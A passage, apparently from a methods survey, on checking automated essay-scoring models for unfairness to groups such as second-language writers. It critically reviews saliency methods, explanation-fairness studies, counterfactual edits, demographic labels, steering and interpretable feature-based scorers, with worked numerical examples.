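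| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Plain gradients had the strongest biases. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, they mostly highlighted the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients highlighted positions more evenly in that test, but highlighted full stops more often than commas. ModernBERT was not less biased than BERT overall. On the third dataset, its average position bias was lower (0.06 against 0.30), but its bias towards certain tokens was larger.

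The models themselves may cause some of this unevenness. A network trained on random labels can still react to the first token by accident, and a saliency map that showed this would be correct. Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared the methods with each other on the same models. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, plain gradients differed most from the other methods in which positions they chose. In all six, the method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread across positions. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that an outlying method is more likely to be wrong.

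I would give this less weight than they do, because if five methods are close to an even spread and the sixth is far from it, the sixth will also be far from the other five. Methods can also differ because they measure different things, as gradients and Shapley values do.

Deletion tests didn't expose the problem. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients, because the models' outputs hardly depended on any token.

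The second experiment used real sentences. The models could tell almost perfectly whether a text contained causal language, such as "because" or "depend on". Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all not, and Kamp and colleagues included each set of three in all six possible orders. If order didn't matter, the top-scoring word would fall in the first, second and third sentences equally often. With BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal language. The biases were smaller than in the artificial data. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME.

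LIME on BERT mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "increases", while Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT also picked punctuation and words like "the". All the methods gave the top value to these tokens more often when a text had no causal language, because they have to assign saliency to something in the text and can't highlight a missing word.

### How these preferences could separate two groups

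Take a scoring model that deducts 0.10 points for every misspelling, wherever it stands, and a method that overstates words near the start. The method reports −0.20 for a misspelling in the first fifth of an essay and −0.075 for one further on. If a writer's misspellings are spread evenly, the average is still correct:

0.2 × (−0.20) + 0.8 × (−0.075) = −0.10

But if group A makes 60 percent of its misspellings in the first fifth and group B makes 20 percent of its misspellings there, the averages are −0.15 and −0.10. The model then seems to penalize group A 50 percent more than group B for the same mistake.

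Differences in essay length can also make a saliency method's errors look like a difference between groups. Suppose every misspelling has a true value of −0.10, and the method doubles the values of the first 20 words but gets the rest right. If misspellings are spread evenly, the method gives them an average value of −0.12 in a 100-word essay and −0.11 in a 200-word essay, so a group that writes shorter essays seems to lose more per misspelling.

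Matching essays on their human scores removes neither effect. Comparing only misspellings at similar positions removes both, but an auditor still can't tell whether the method or the model treats the opening differently. SkipFlow, for example, may have depended on the first few lines. To find out, an auditor can use Kamp and colleagues' reordering on answers whose sentences make sense in any order, swapping the sentences and scoring the answers again. If the score stays the same but the saliency of a misspelling changes a lot, the method is more likely to be the cause.

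A saliency method's bias toward particular words is harder to deal with. For example, second-language writers might more often paraphrase "evaporation" when answering a science question, and a model might give them low scores because the keyword is missing. If the method then puts negative saliency on "the", "of" and the full stops, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model took points off for these writers' grammar rather than for the missing keyword.

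### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Two studies from 2022 tested whether explanations are equally good for everyone, using tables of personal data. Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's simple formula reproduces the model's predictions. For a neural network that predicted who would pass the US bar exam, LIME's accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below its overall accuracy. For a network that predicted deaths in intensive care, the largest shortfall was 0.8 points.

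SHAP showed no such gaps when its explanations included every feature, because completeness rules them out. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features. An auditor who shows only the ten most important words of an essay could run into the same problem.

Making the model fairer only partly reduced the differences between groups in explanation quality. On the bar exam data, the average difference in a decision tree's fidelity fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the difference was still 7.0 points when measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off between pass and fail. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the smallest.

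In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six methods on three datasets, measuring fidelity and other properties of the explanations. They found a significant difference between groups in 18.5 percent of 162 comparisons, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The rate was highest for Integrated Gradients (33.3 percent), followed by SHAP (29.6 percent), while LIME's was 11.1 percent. Most of the differences in fidelity occurred with neural networks rather than linear models.

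One of Dai and colleagues' measures counts the features with noticeable saliency. They point out that a difference between groups in this count may be accurate, since a model can rely on more features for one group than for another. The same caution applies to much of the later work.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) examines four possible causes of such disparities: small samples, a shift in the kinds of people in the data, a shift in how their features relate to the outcome, and missing variables. Essay scoring could easily involve all four. For example, a developer may have few training essays by second-language writers, and those may come from an earlier year with a different mix of first languages.

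### Gender differences in explanations of text

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended this work to language models. They tested BERT, TinyBERT, FairBERTa, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 with the same six kinds of method as in the table above, and calculated seven measures for every explanation:

- **Comprehensiveness** and **sufficiency** are the two deletion tests from *ERASER*.
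- **Soft comprehensiveness** replaces deletion with partial masking. A word with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80 percent of the entries in its embedding.
- **Soft sufficiency** does the reverse, so the same word keeps about 80 percent of them.
- **The Gini index** shows how far the saliency is concentrated on a few words.
- **Sparsity** is the share of words whose saliency reaches a threshold, here 0.1 in either direction.
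- **Sensitivity** is the largest relative change in the explanation that a very small change to the input can cause.

The study used two versions of GECO, a set of 1,610 sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The model has to name the gender of either the whole sentence or its subject. Another 1,675 pairs, generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, test whether a model recognizes a gender stereotype. The study also turned the COMPAS records on reoffending into short texts.

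Across 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4 percent showed a significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8 percent, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. This is a low threshold, at which a random explanation from the group with higher values has a higher value than one from the other group about 56 percent of the time. Still, no method did well, with the share of combinations that met the threshold ranging from 49 percent for Integrated Gradients to 60 percent for Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input. The share was 59 percent for SHAP and 57 percent for LIME.

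The differences were most common on GECO, where the model had to predict gender. More than 95 percent of the soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency comparisons were significant on GECO, but fewer than 40 percent on COMPAS and 20 percent on the stereotypes. For ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the share fell much less, to 63 and 71.5 percent. Sensitivity differed by at least 0.2 standard deviations in 85 percent of runs on GECO, 45 percent on COMPAS and 42 percent on the stereotypes.

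Dhaini and colleagues then checked whether biased models caused the disparities. On the whole-sentence version of GECO, BERT identified 99.6 percent of the male sentences and 99.1 percent of the female ones. They also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, to rule out stereotypes learned in earlier training. With these models, more than 80 percent of the comparisons still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparities.

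I don't think the experiment establishes this. A model can be equally accurate for both genders and still handle them differently. For example, a GECO model could answer "male" unless it finds a female word. Deleting "she" would then lower the probability of "female" from, say, 0.99 to 0.01, while deleting "he" would leave the probability of "male" at 0.99. Comprehensiveness would be 0.98 for the female sentence and 0 for the male one, even though the model gets both right and the explanation correctly identifies the pronoun each time.

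The results fit this possibility. Female sentences had higher soft comprehensiveness, and male sentences kept more of their probability under the soft sufficiency test. Dhaini and colleagues also found that the direction of the differences in faithfulness often depended more on the model than on the method. A model trained from scratch could still have a default answer, because a model can learn one even from perfectly balanced data.

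Gender is not the label in COMPAS, but its male and female records differ in other ways, and the models' predictions were less even. RoBERTa's two accuracy rates on COMPAS were 0 and 1, which suggests that it gave everyone the same prediction.

A study of scoring models could separate these causes better. Both groups get scores on the same scale, so an auditor can compare explanations for essays with the same model score instead of explanations for two opposite answers. Using pairs of essays that differ only in a few planted errors would also keep length and content equal.

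Even random errors can create a false difference between groups if an auditor averages absolute values. Suppose a feature has no effect in either group, but the method's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 points for native speakers and 0.10 for second-language writers. The signed averages are both close to 0, but the averages of the absolute values are about 0.04 and 0.08, so the feature seems to matter twice as much for second-language writers.

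### Agreement with the words that people marked

Talukdar and colleagues studied a different kind of quality. HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. For each post, Talukdar and colleagues ranked the words by saliency and calculated how well the ranking matched these marks. The value is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. They averaged it over the posts about each of eight groups, such as women, refugees and Jews, and took the largest difference:

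gap = highest group average − lowest group average

| Model | Agreement, Integrated Gradients | Gap | Agreement, SHAP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa with extra training | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

For BERT with Integrated Gradients, agreement averaged 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, which implies a gap of 0.11, larger than the stated 0.08.

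The extra training had two parts. The first taught the model to predict which words people had marked, and the second made it harder for another network to guess the group from the model's hidden state. The first part alone reduced the gap for Integrated Gradients only from 0.058 to 0.052. The second alone reduced it to 0.036, and both together reduced it to 0.030. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.748 to 0.763.

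These results come from a single random seed, and the SHAP figures come from only 1,400 rows. The gap is the highest group value minus the lowest, so it is never negative and tends to grow with the number of groups. The reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. With that standard deviation and 175 independent rows in each of eight groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.065. Many posts count towards several groups, which lowers this figure, but BERT's SHAP gap of 0.07 was not statistically significant.

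The proportion of words that people marked also affects the score. A random ranking scores roughly that proportion, so if people marked 30 percent of the words in posts about one group and 22 percent in posts about another, a random saliency map would produce a gap of about 0.08 between the groups.

Agreement with people's marks measures a saliency map's plausibility, not its faithfulness, as Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge. Confusing the two could reverse the conclusion of an audit of scores. If a model that scores science answers deducts points for "leafs", a faithful map will highlight that word, though graders wouldn't mark it. Agreement would then be lower for second-language writers because their maps correctly show an unfair deduction.

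Training a model to close this gap could help if it led the model to stop deducting points for "leafs". But it could also produce saliency maps that look right while the model still deducts those points. The only way to distinguish these outcomes is to test the scores.

Talukdar and colleagues cite *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023), by Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, as earlier evidence that fairness and explainability don't necessarily improve together in language tasks. Their own comparison is consistent with that, since RoBERTa classified posts better than BERT but still had a gap in its explanations.

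### Sanity checks and disagreement between methods

Researchers questioned saliency methods before they studied differences between groups. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues argued that a useful map must change when the model changes. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a normal model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods for images, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that didn't depend on the model's weights or its training data.

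Later work accepted the principle behind the sanity checks but questioned their conclusions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with two objects and trained models to respond to only one, so it was known where the saliency should appear. Guided backpropagation passed this check. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that the original tests ignored the signs of the saliency values, and argues that a method can fail the tests for reasons other than ignoring the model.

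The two-object design would work for essays. A developer could join each essay to an unrelated paragraph, train a copy of the scoring model to score only the essay, and measure how much saliency the method assigns to the paragraph. If swapping the paragraph for another doesn't change the copy's score, but the method assigns more saliency to paragraphs by one group of writers, the method makes larger errors on that group's writing.

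Saliency methods also disagree with each other on the same text. Kamp and colleagues cite several studies that found this. In one, the methods differed in how much they favoured nouns, determiners or punctuation, but they often chose words from the same phrase. Adding up saliency over phrases or named features may therefore give more consistent results than comparing single words.

Two saliency methods can disagree even when both are correct, as occlusion and Shapley values did in the earlier example of five misspellings with one shared penalty. Two methods with the same unsuitable baseline can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that they are correct.

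### Checks for a comparison of essay scores

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that observational data can't establish whether explanations are fair without causal assumptions. For essay scores, this means collecting more saliency maps won't show whether a difference comes from the model or the saliency method. An auditor has to change something and see whether the difference remains.

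An auditor should compare several methods that work differently, such as Integrated Gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values. The auditor can run Integrated Gradients and Shapley values twice, once with a padding baseline and once with an average essay. The features and the matching should stay the same throughout. If misspelling lowers second-language writers' scores by 0.05 points more than other writers' under one method and 0.04 points less under another, the auditor shouldn't report either figure as the model's behaviour before finding out why they differ.

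Deletion tests should be run separately for each group, because an average over all essays can hide a method's poor performance on a tenth of them. The tests should delete the same proportion of words from every essay and subtract the effect of deleting random words. For example, deleting the top-ranked words might lower the score by 0.9 points in group A and 0.7 in group B, while deleting random words lowers it by 0.5 and 0.2. The corrected drops are then 0.4 points in A and 0.5 in B, so the uncorrected drops would wrongly suggest that the method works better for A.

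The same test can check one feature directly. Suppose the misspelled words have a total saliency of −0.16 in group A and −0.10 in group B, but replacing them all with a neutral placeholder raises the score by 0.10 in both. The extra −0.06 in group A is probably an error of the saliency method. The placeholder may affect the groups differently, so it's worth trying more than one placeholder.

Retraining the scoring model with different random seeds can test whether a group difference recurs. In Kamp and colleagues' artificial data, the preferred positions and tokens changed from one seed to another by more than chance. If five retrained models give group differences of −0.04, −0.01, +0.02, −0.03 and +0.01, the average is −0.01 and the training data doesn't reliably produce a difference. The model in use could still be one of the biased ones, so retraining can't rule out bias in that model.

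A copy of the model trained on the same essays with shuffled human scores is a useful control because it can't learn what earns a good score. Its saliency values will probably be small, so the auditor should compare each feature's share of the total absolute saliency rather than its saliency in points. If misspelling's share is also larger for second-language writers in this copy, and by a similar amount, the difference has little to do with what the real model learned about scoring.

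The auditor shuffles the group labels among essays with the same question and human score, recalculates the difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 12 of the shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. Essays by the same writer should all get the same label in each shuffle. Shuffling also gives the right comparison for a gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups, because it shows how large that gap gets by chance.

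A small p-value here doesn't show that the saliency method is accurate. In the example where the method overstated the importance of words near the start, group A made more of its misspellings there. Shuffling the group labels breaks the link between group and position, so the false difference of −0.05 would look highly significant in a large sample. The auditor would find the error only by comparing misspellings at the same positions or by testing how they affect the score.

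## Changing the response or the model to test what the score depends on

To find out whether "leafs" costs a writer points, an auditor can correct it to "leaves" and score the essay again. This is a counterfactual edit, a change to one property of a response that leaves everything else as it was:

effect of the edit = F(edited response) − F(original response)

Researchers can change a response and compare the scores without choosing a baseline or a rule for dividing a score among words. They can also test the effect of adding a missing word, such as "the", which a saliency map can't show because it only covers words already in the response. It is hard, however, to change only one thing. Researchers can also change the model's internal state instead of the text, or build a scorer whose features and weights are visible from the start.

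### Edits to answers on a situational judgment test

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, edited answers to a situational judgment test. Such a test describes a problem, such as two friends disagreeing about how to run a group project, and asks what they should do. It measures skills like teamwork and problem-solving, not spelling, grammar or vocabulary. Models from the GPT-5 family detect features of a good answer, such as a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression trained on human ratings converts these features into a score from 1 to 5.

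Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in various ways and scored them again. The table gives each effect in standard deviations.

| Change to the answer | Average score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Add a copy of the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the problem | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | +0.16 |
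| Put random errors in 5% of characters | 3.06 | −0.04 |
| Put random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Put random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Rewrite at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewrite at a college reading level | 3.22 | +0.10 |
| Pair with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Pair with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

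The last two rows show that the scores can change. If a scorer gave everybody a 3, spelling and padding wouldn't affect its scores, but neither would answering the wrong question. Scorers also differ in how they respond to the first edit. Copying the whole answer lowered the scores here, but Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which it raised a transformer's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

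The spelling results are reassuring about typing mistakes but less so about second-language writing. The program inserted, deleted and replaced letters at random, which turned "spelling errors" into "speloiVg errgprs" in one example. Walsh and Ivan regard this as a worst case because human errors are more predictable. That is true for legibility, but a model could ignore random errors and still react to "temperatur" and "leafs", which, unlike random letters, carry information about the writer.

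The reading-level results look small because each rewrite is compared with the original. The simplest and most complex versions differ from each other by 0.33 points. The simplest versions were also 22 percent shorter than the originals, so part of their lower score may be due to lost content.

Averages over all test takers can also hide an effect on one group. Of the 318 students who wrote the answers, 58 described their English as good or advanced rather than native or close to it. If errors in 5 percent of characters lowered those students' scores by an average of 0.27 points and did not change anyone else's, the overall average would fall by about 0.05 points, which is the drop in the table. Walsh and Ivan, who both work for the company that runs the test, do not report results by group. They could compute them from the same scores and the language labels they already have, although the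 estimate for the 58 students would be imprecise.

### Why second-language grammar is harder to edit

Essays A and B, the invented pair about city trees, make the same argument by design. An auditor usually has only an essay like B and has to create its counterpart by correcting the errors. B needs five corrections ("temperature", "leaves", "evaporates", "do" and "has"), none of which changes what the writer claims about trees.

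Real errors are often harder to correct without changing the meaning. Suppose a student writes "the water evaporate the air and it is cool". An auditor might correct this to "the water evaporates into the air and cools it", but the student may not have known that. If the corrected answer gets a higher science score, the increase may come from the better grammar or from an explanation that the auditor supplied.

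Dialect creates the same problem even when the response has no errors. In African American English, "the streets be hot" means that the streets are usually hot. Changing "be" to "are" produces standard English but loses the sense of "usually".

Adding errors to a fluent essay avoids this guesswork, because the meaning is clear beforehand. However, the essay keeps a native speaker's vocabulary and sentence structure, and a scoring model may have seen few real essays that combine these with errors. The edits can also change more than intended. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) used a language model to worsen English test answers on one rubric criterion at a time. When it was supposed to damage only spelling and punctuation, it also removed capital letters from the beginnings of sentences, which a scoring model might treat as weak grammar. Two trained raters identified the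 intended criterion in all 104 altered answers, which shows that the intended change was recognizable but doesn't rule out other changes.

On a language test, grammar is part of what the score is meant to measure, so removing grammar errors always changes the quality of the response. Such an edit can only test whether the size of the penalty matches the rubric, or whether equally severe errors lower some writers' scores more than others'.

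Leaving out errors can avoid this problem. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in grammatical English with features typical of either native or non-native academic writing. The non-native versions had a narrower vocabulary and plainer phrasing. The team also made two other versions of each paper, one worded more confidently and one more cautiously, and asked six language models to review the papers. Confident wording raised the ratings strongly and consistently, while the effect of native-like style was much smaller and varied by model.

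This is peer review rather than the scoring of students, and omitting errors leaves out much of what distinguishes essay B. But comparing two rewrites with each other rather than one rewrite with the original is worth copying, because any effect of Claude's own style on the reviewer is then likely to be present in both versions and cancel out.

The checks on content are less convincing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar each rewrite was to the original, where 1 means identical. The cautious versions scored 0.998, although they contained 13.6 hedges such as "may" or "appears" per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals. A measure that changes so little when hedging increases ninefold could also miss a change in the strength of a claim. A second measure, of factual consistency, was more sensitive, and these versions scored 0.895 on it. For student essays,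 a better check would be to have human raters score the ideas in both versions without knowing which is which.

### Splitting a score gap with rewrites

Rewrites can also help separate the parts of a score gap between groups that come from content and from wording. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, studied persuasive essays by American school students, where students from richer backgrounds scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6. They had a language model write several versions of each essay with the same arguments but different wording. Human raters never saw these versions, so Kunievsky and Pertusi predicted their scores with models trained on the original human scores, one for richer students and one for poorer students.

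They attribute 69 percent of the gap (about 0.46 points) to content, 26 percent (about 0.17 points) to style and 5 percent (about 0.03 points) to differences between the two scoring models. The share for style rose from around 25 percent in grade 6 to over 40 percent in grade 11.

The 0.17 points are not a measure of bias, since an essay test may legitimately reward style. The split also assumes that content and style add up:

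score = content part + style part

Kunievsky and Pertusi note that raters may see an idea as weaker when it is badly expressed. In that case, the contributions of the idea and its expression don't simply add up. If a scorer gives a point for an idea only when the sentence is also clear, the point depends on both, and any way of dividing it between them is a convention, as with the Shapley values for a reason and an example. The scoring models were also trained on student essays, so they may be less accurate on text written by a language model.

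### Telling the model who wrote the response

Another test keeps the essay unchanged and adds information about the writer. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* compares two versions of a scorer built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. One version received the question and the essay, while the other also received labels for the writer's gender, race, income, disability and English-learner status, both in training and when scoring essays.

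The labels made the scorer worse, lowering its QWK from 0.727 to 0.656 and the number of group comparisons with no significant difference in error from 15 to 12 out of 19. Average scores rose in every group, but they rose more for students with disabilities (0.20 points, compared with 0.13 for other students) and for English learners (0.17, compared with 0.13 for others). The paper concludes that the labels led the model to favour disadvantaged groups.

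A simpler explanation is that scores are pulled towards the middle, as in the noisy simulated scorer earlier, which raises the scores of groups with low averages. Across the 14 groups in the paper, the rise in score correlates with the average human score at about −0.87. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could give the second model the same essay with and without the label "English learner" and compare the scores. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2024), cited in the paper, came closer to this test. They swapped personal names from different ethnic groups and found no significant effect on a scorer built on BERT.

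Such a comparison is easy with prompted models because they don't need retraining. *Fairness vs. Overcorrection* (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 score writing by 652 adolescents with the response alone, with demographic information added, with a rubric added, and with both added. The demographic information raised scores for several groups, including transgender and LGBQ+ youth. The rubric lowered scores, and the two effects offset each other when the models received both.

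An offset of this kind can leave the unfairness in place. Suppose the label adds 0.3 points for one group and nothing for the others, and the rubric takes 0.3 points off everyone. The first group's average is then unchanged, but the other groups' averages fall by 0.3 points, so the label still makes a difference of 0.3 points between the groups.

*Beyond the Score* found that demographic information also shifted the models' written justifications towards formal structure. A model may have changed its criteria, which then changed the score, or it may have changed the score first and then produced reasons to fit. A researcher could distinguish between these by fixing the criteria in the prompt and checking whether the demographic information still changes the score.

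### Why a label doesn't stand in for a proxy feature

Scoring models normally receive no label, so the effect of adding one matters mainly as a clue to what the model does with the text. It is a poor clue, because the two effects can even have opposite signs. Suppose a model scores essays as

score = quality + 0.2 × (label says "English learner") − 0.3 × (text has signs of a second language)

Adding the label raises the score by 0.2 points, so the model appears to favor English learners. But essays in an actual exam have no label, and the writer of essay B loses 0.3 points. Both results are plausible if developers trained the model to treat named groups with care, because that training may not change how the model scores a spelling that only suggests a group.

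The results of a label test also depend on which words the researcher chooses, and none of those words appear in students' essays. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added notes about an author's identity to answers on standard AI benchmarks. A note naming a negatively perceived group, such as "provided by an extremist", made the model Llama 3.1 8B rate the answers an average of 0.94 points lower on a ten-point scale. A note naming a positively perceived group also lowered the ratings, by 0.19 points.

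A prompted model can also infer the writer's background from the essay, as Yang and colleagues showed with GPT-4o. When it does, the correct label adds no new information, so the score might stay the same even if the model is biased. Removing the signs of the writer's background from the text would reveal the bias, but this again requires editing second-language writing, which is difficult.

### Adding a direction to the internal state

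Changing the internal state avoids editing the text, and it addresses the question that a probe leaves open, whether a model uses the group information it encodes. In a method called steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state at one layer and let the rest of the model run as usual:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v is a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and α is the strength of the change. Researchers usually get v by subtracting the average hidden state of one set of texts from that of another.

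Huang and colleagues did this with 25 open models of up to 10 billion parameters and an English test for Taiwanese college students. They calculated a direction for each of six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, from the pairs of original and worsened answers described above. They then added these directions while the models scored the worsened answers, and recorded how the expected score changed.

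For five of the criteria, adding the matching direction raised the score by between 0.17 and 0.36 points on average. For relevance of the argument, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. But adding a direction for a different criterion raised the score almost as much. When an answer had damaged grammar, for example, the vocabulary direction raised the score about as much as the grammar direction. Over all comparisons, the advantage of the matching direction was 0.007 points, or less than 2 percent of its effect. For the quarter of directions estimated most reliably, it was about 8 percent.

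Huang and colleagues' control tests rule out the idea that any disturbance raises the score. Random directions lowered it by about 0.10 points, and so did the criterion directions after they removed the component that all of them share. They conclude that the models have one shared control for quality that can be adjusted in several ways, rather than a separate control for each criterion. If this also held for operational scorers, it would be a problem for tests that report separate scores for Ideas and Conventions.

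The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it measured only an overall score. Suppose a model computes grammar and vocabulary scores separately and averages them. Raising either by one point would raise the overall score by half a point, whichever of the two the answer lacked. The matching direction would then have no advantage, even though the model keeps the criteria separate. A stronger test would ask for separate scores for grammar and vocabulary and check whether the grammar direction changes only the grammar score. The models were also base models, not trained to follow instructions, and their scores agreed only modestly with human scores (a median correlation of 0.41).

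Xu and colleagues used steering to study bias. For each irrelevant cue, such as the note about the author's identity, they calculated a direction from pairs of answers with and without the cue. They added this direction to the hidden state for answers without the cue and measured how far the distribution of ratings moved. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for a negative identity note moved the distribution by 2.65 points. Directions for other cues moved it by 1.04 points on average, and random directions moved it by 0.28.

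The comparison with other cues is more informative than the one with a random direction, which is easy to beat because it has almost nothing to do with the rating. The 1.04 points suggest that part of the effect comes from something the cues share, perhaps a general tendency to rate lower, and that the rest is specific to identity. Steering also worked in reverse for three other cues, where subtracting the direction from answers with the cue undid 52 to 62 percent of the shift in ratings.

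These figures show that the direction can change ratings, but they don't measure its effect in normal use. Xu and colleagues chose the strength that moved the ratings furthest while keeping at least 93 percent of the outputs valid and limiting how much the ranking of answers changed. They also calculated the directions only from pairs where the rating had changed by at least two points, which favours directions with large effects. The identity note lowered ratings by 0.94 points on average, about a third of the change steering produced.

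### Removing group information from a scoring model

Neither study steered a scoring model along a direction for a group of writers. Someone who wanted to do so could calculate v as the difference between the average hidden states of second-language and other essays, scale it to length 1, and remove it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

In the earlier toy model, q is the quality of an essay and g is 1 if the essay has signs of a second language. If v points purely along g, removing it sets g to 0. This doesn't change the scores from a scorer that uses only q, but it raises second-language writers' scores by 0.3 points if the scorer computes q − 0.3g.

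The test can give a false result if the groups also differ in quality. Suppose second-language writers average 0.5 points lower on q. Then v, the difference between the groups, is −0.5 in q and 1 in g. Removing v from an essay with q = 3 and g = 1 gives q = 2.8 and g = 1.4. The first scorer's score falls by 0.2 points, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the scorer uses group membership. Calculating v from essays with the same human score reduces this problem, though errors in the human scores may leave some difference in quality.

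The controls should follow those of Huang et al. and Xu et al. Besides random directions, the auditor could remove a direction for something unrelated to the writer's group, such as which of two questions the essay answers. If removing the group direction narrows the matched score gap but removing the control directions doesn't, the scorer probably uses group information.

### Switching off attention to a feature

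Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, measured how a feature affected a gap between groups instead of single predictions. They used classifiers rather than scoring models, each with one layer of attention over its input features, so setting a feature's attention weight to zero stopped that feature from affecting the output. In a transformer with many layers, information about a word can reach the output by other routes.

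Their measure of fairness was the statistical parity difference (SPD), the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions. The contribution of a feature is

SPD with all features − SPD with the feature switched off

A positive result means that the feature widens the gap.

One of their artificial datasets shows why removing the group label isn't enough. A proxy feature is present half the time and predicts the correct answer 70 percent of the time. Group membership agrees with the proxy in 90 percent of cases but adds nothing to the prediction. A model that uses only the proxy, not the group label, still gives a positive prediction to 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, an SPD of 0.8. As expected, switching off the group label hardly changed the gap, while switching off the proxy greatly reduced both the gap and the accuracy.

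They also tested the method on short biographies, where a model had to tell nurses from dentists. The share of nurses it identified correctly differed by 19 percentage points between women and men. Switching off attention to gendered words after training reduced this difference to 2.5 points, and accuracy fell only from 0.958 to 0.951. Deleting the same words before training left a difference of 6.2 points, perhaps because the new model learned to use other words correlated with gender.

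The same subtraction works for scores. Suppose the matched gap between native speakers and second-language writers is 0.20 points, and correcting the misspellings in every essay reduces it to 0.12. Misspellings then account for 0.08 points of the gap. This figure reflects both how often each group misspells words and how much the model deducts for misspellings. Unlike a sum of saliency values, it comes from scores the model actually gave. Because spelling and grammar errors may be redundant, an auditor should also correct them together.

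### Scoring from named features

All these interventions try to recover something that some scorers make visible from the start. AnalyticScore, the system by Kim and colleagues that turns short answers into understandable features, is one of them. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, describe how it works:

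1. A language model reads students' answers to a question and lists 15 short statements that often occur in them, such as "leaves shade the pavement" in the city trees example.
2. A second model labels each answer for every statement: 2 if it contains a direct paraphrase, 1 for a partial one and 0 for none.
3. A regression trained on human scores gives each label of each statement a weight. The weights for an answer add up to an evidence value, and fixed thresholds turn this value into a score.

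The weights are the same for everybody, so the difference between two groups in average evidence splits exactly:

gap in evidence = Σ weight × (share of group A with the label − share of group B with the label)

The sum runs over all labels of all statements. In the earlier split into prevalence and weight, the whole gap is due to prevalence, because the system cannot weight a label differently for different groups.

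The split is exact for the evidence value but not for the final score. If the threshold for a 2 is an evidence value of 2.0, answers with 1.9 and 2.1 get different scores, while answers with 2.1 and 2.9 may get the same one. An auditor can still divide the final score exactly among the statements by calculating Shapley values. With 15 statements there are 32,768 subsets, and each takes only an addition and a comparison with the thresholds, so the auditor doesn't need to sample.

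This transparency comes with some loss of accuracy. On ten questions in science and reading, AnalyticScore had an average QWK of 0.72, against 0.78 for the best opaque model, a fine-tuned Llama that also received the rubric. The gap was smaller in science (0.04) than in reading (0.08 and 0.09 for the two kinds of text), and it varied a lot by question. AnalyticScore matched the best model on one science question but was 0.18 behind on one reading question. It did better than GPT-4.1 with graded examples in the prompt, which averaged 0.63.

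A bias can remain in the labels. Suppose a direct paraphrase of "water evaporates from the leaves" is worth 1.0 and a partial one 0.4, and that 60 percent of each group expresses the idea. If the system labels all the native speakers' versions as direct but half of the second-language writers' versions as partial, the second-language writers' average score for this statement is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 lower. The exact split attributes this gap to the statement, but it doesn't show whether second-language writers expressed the idea less fully or the system misread their grammar.

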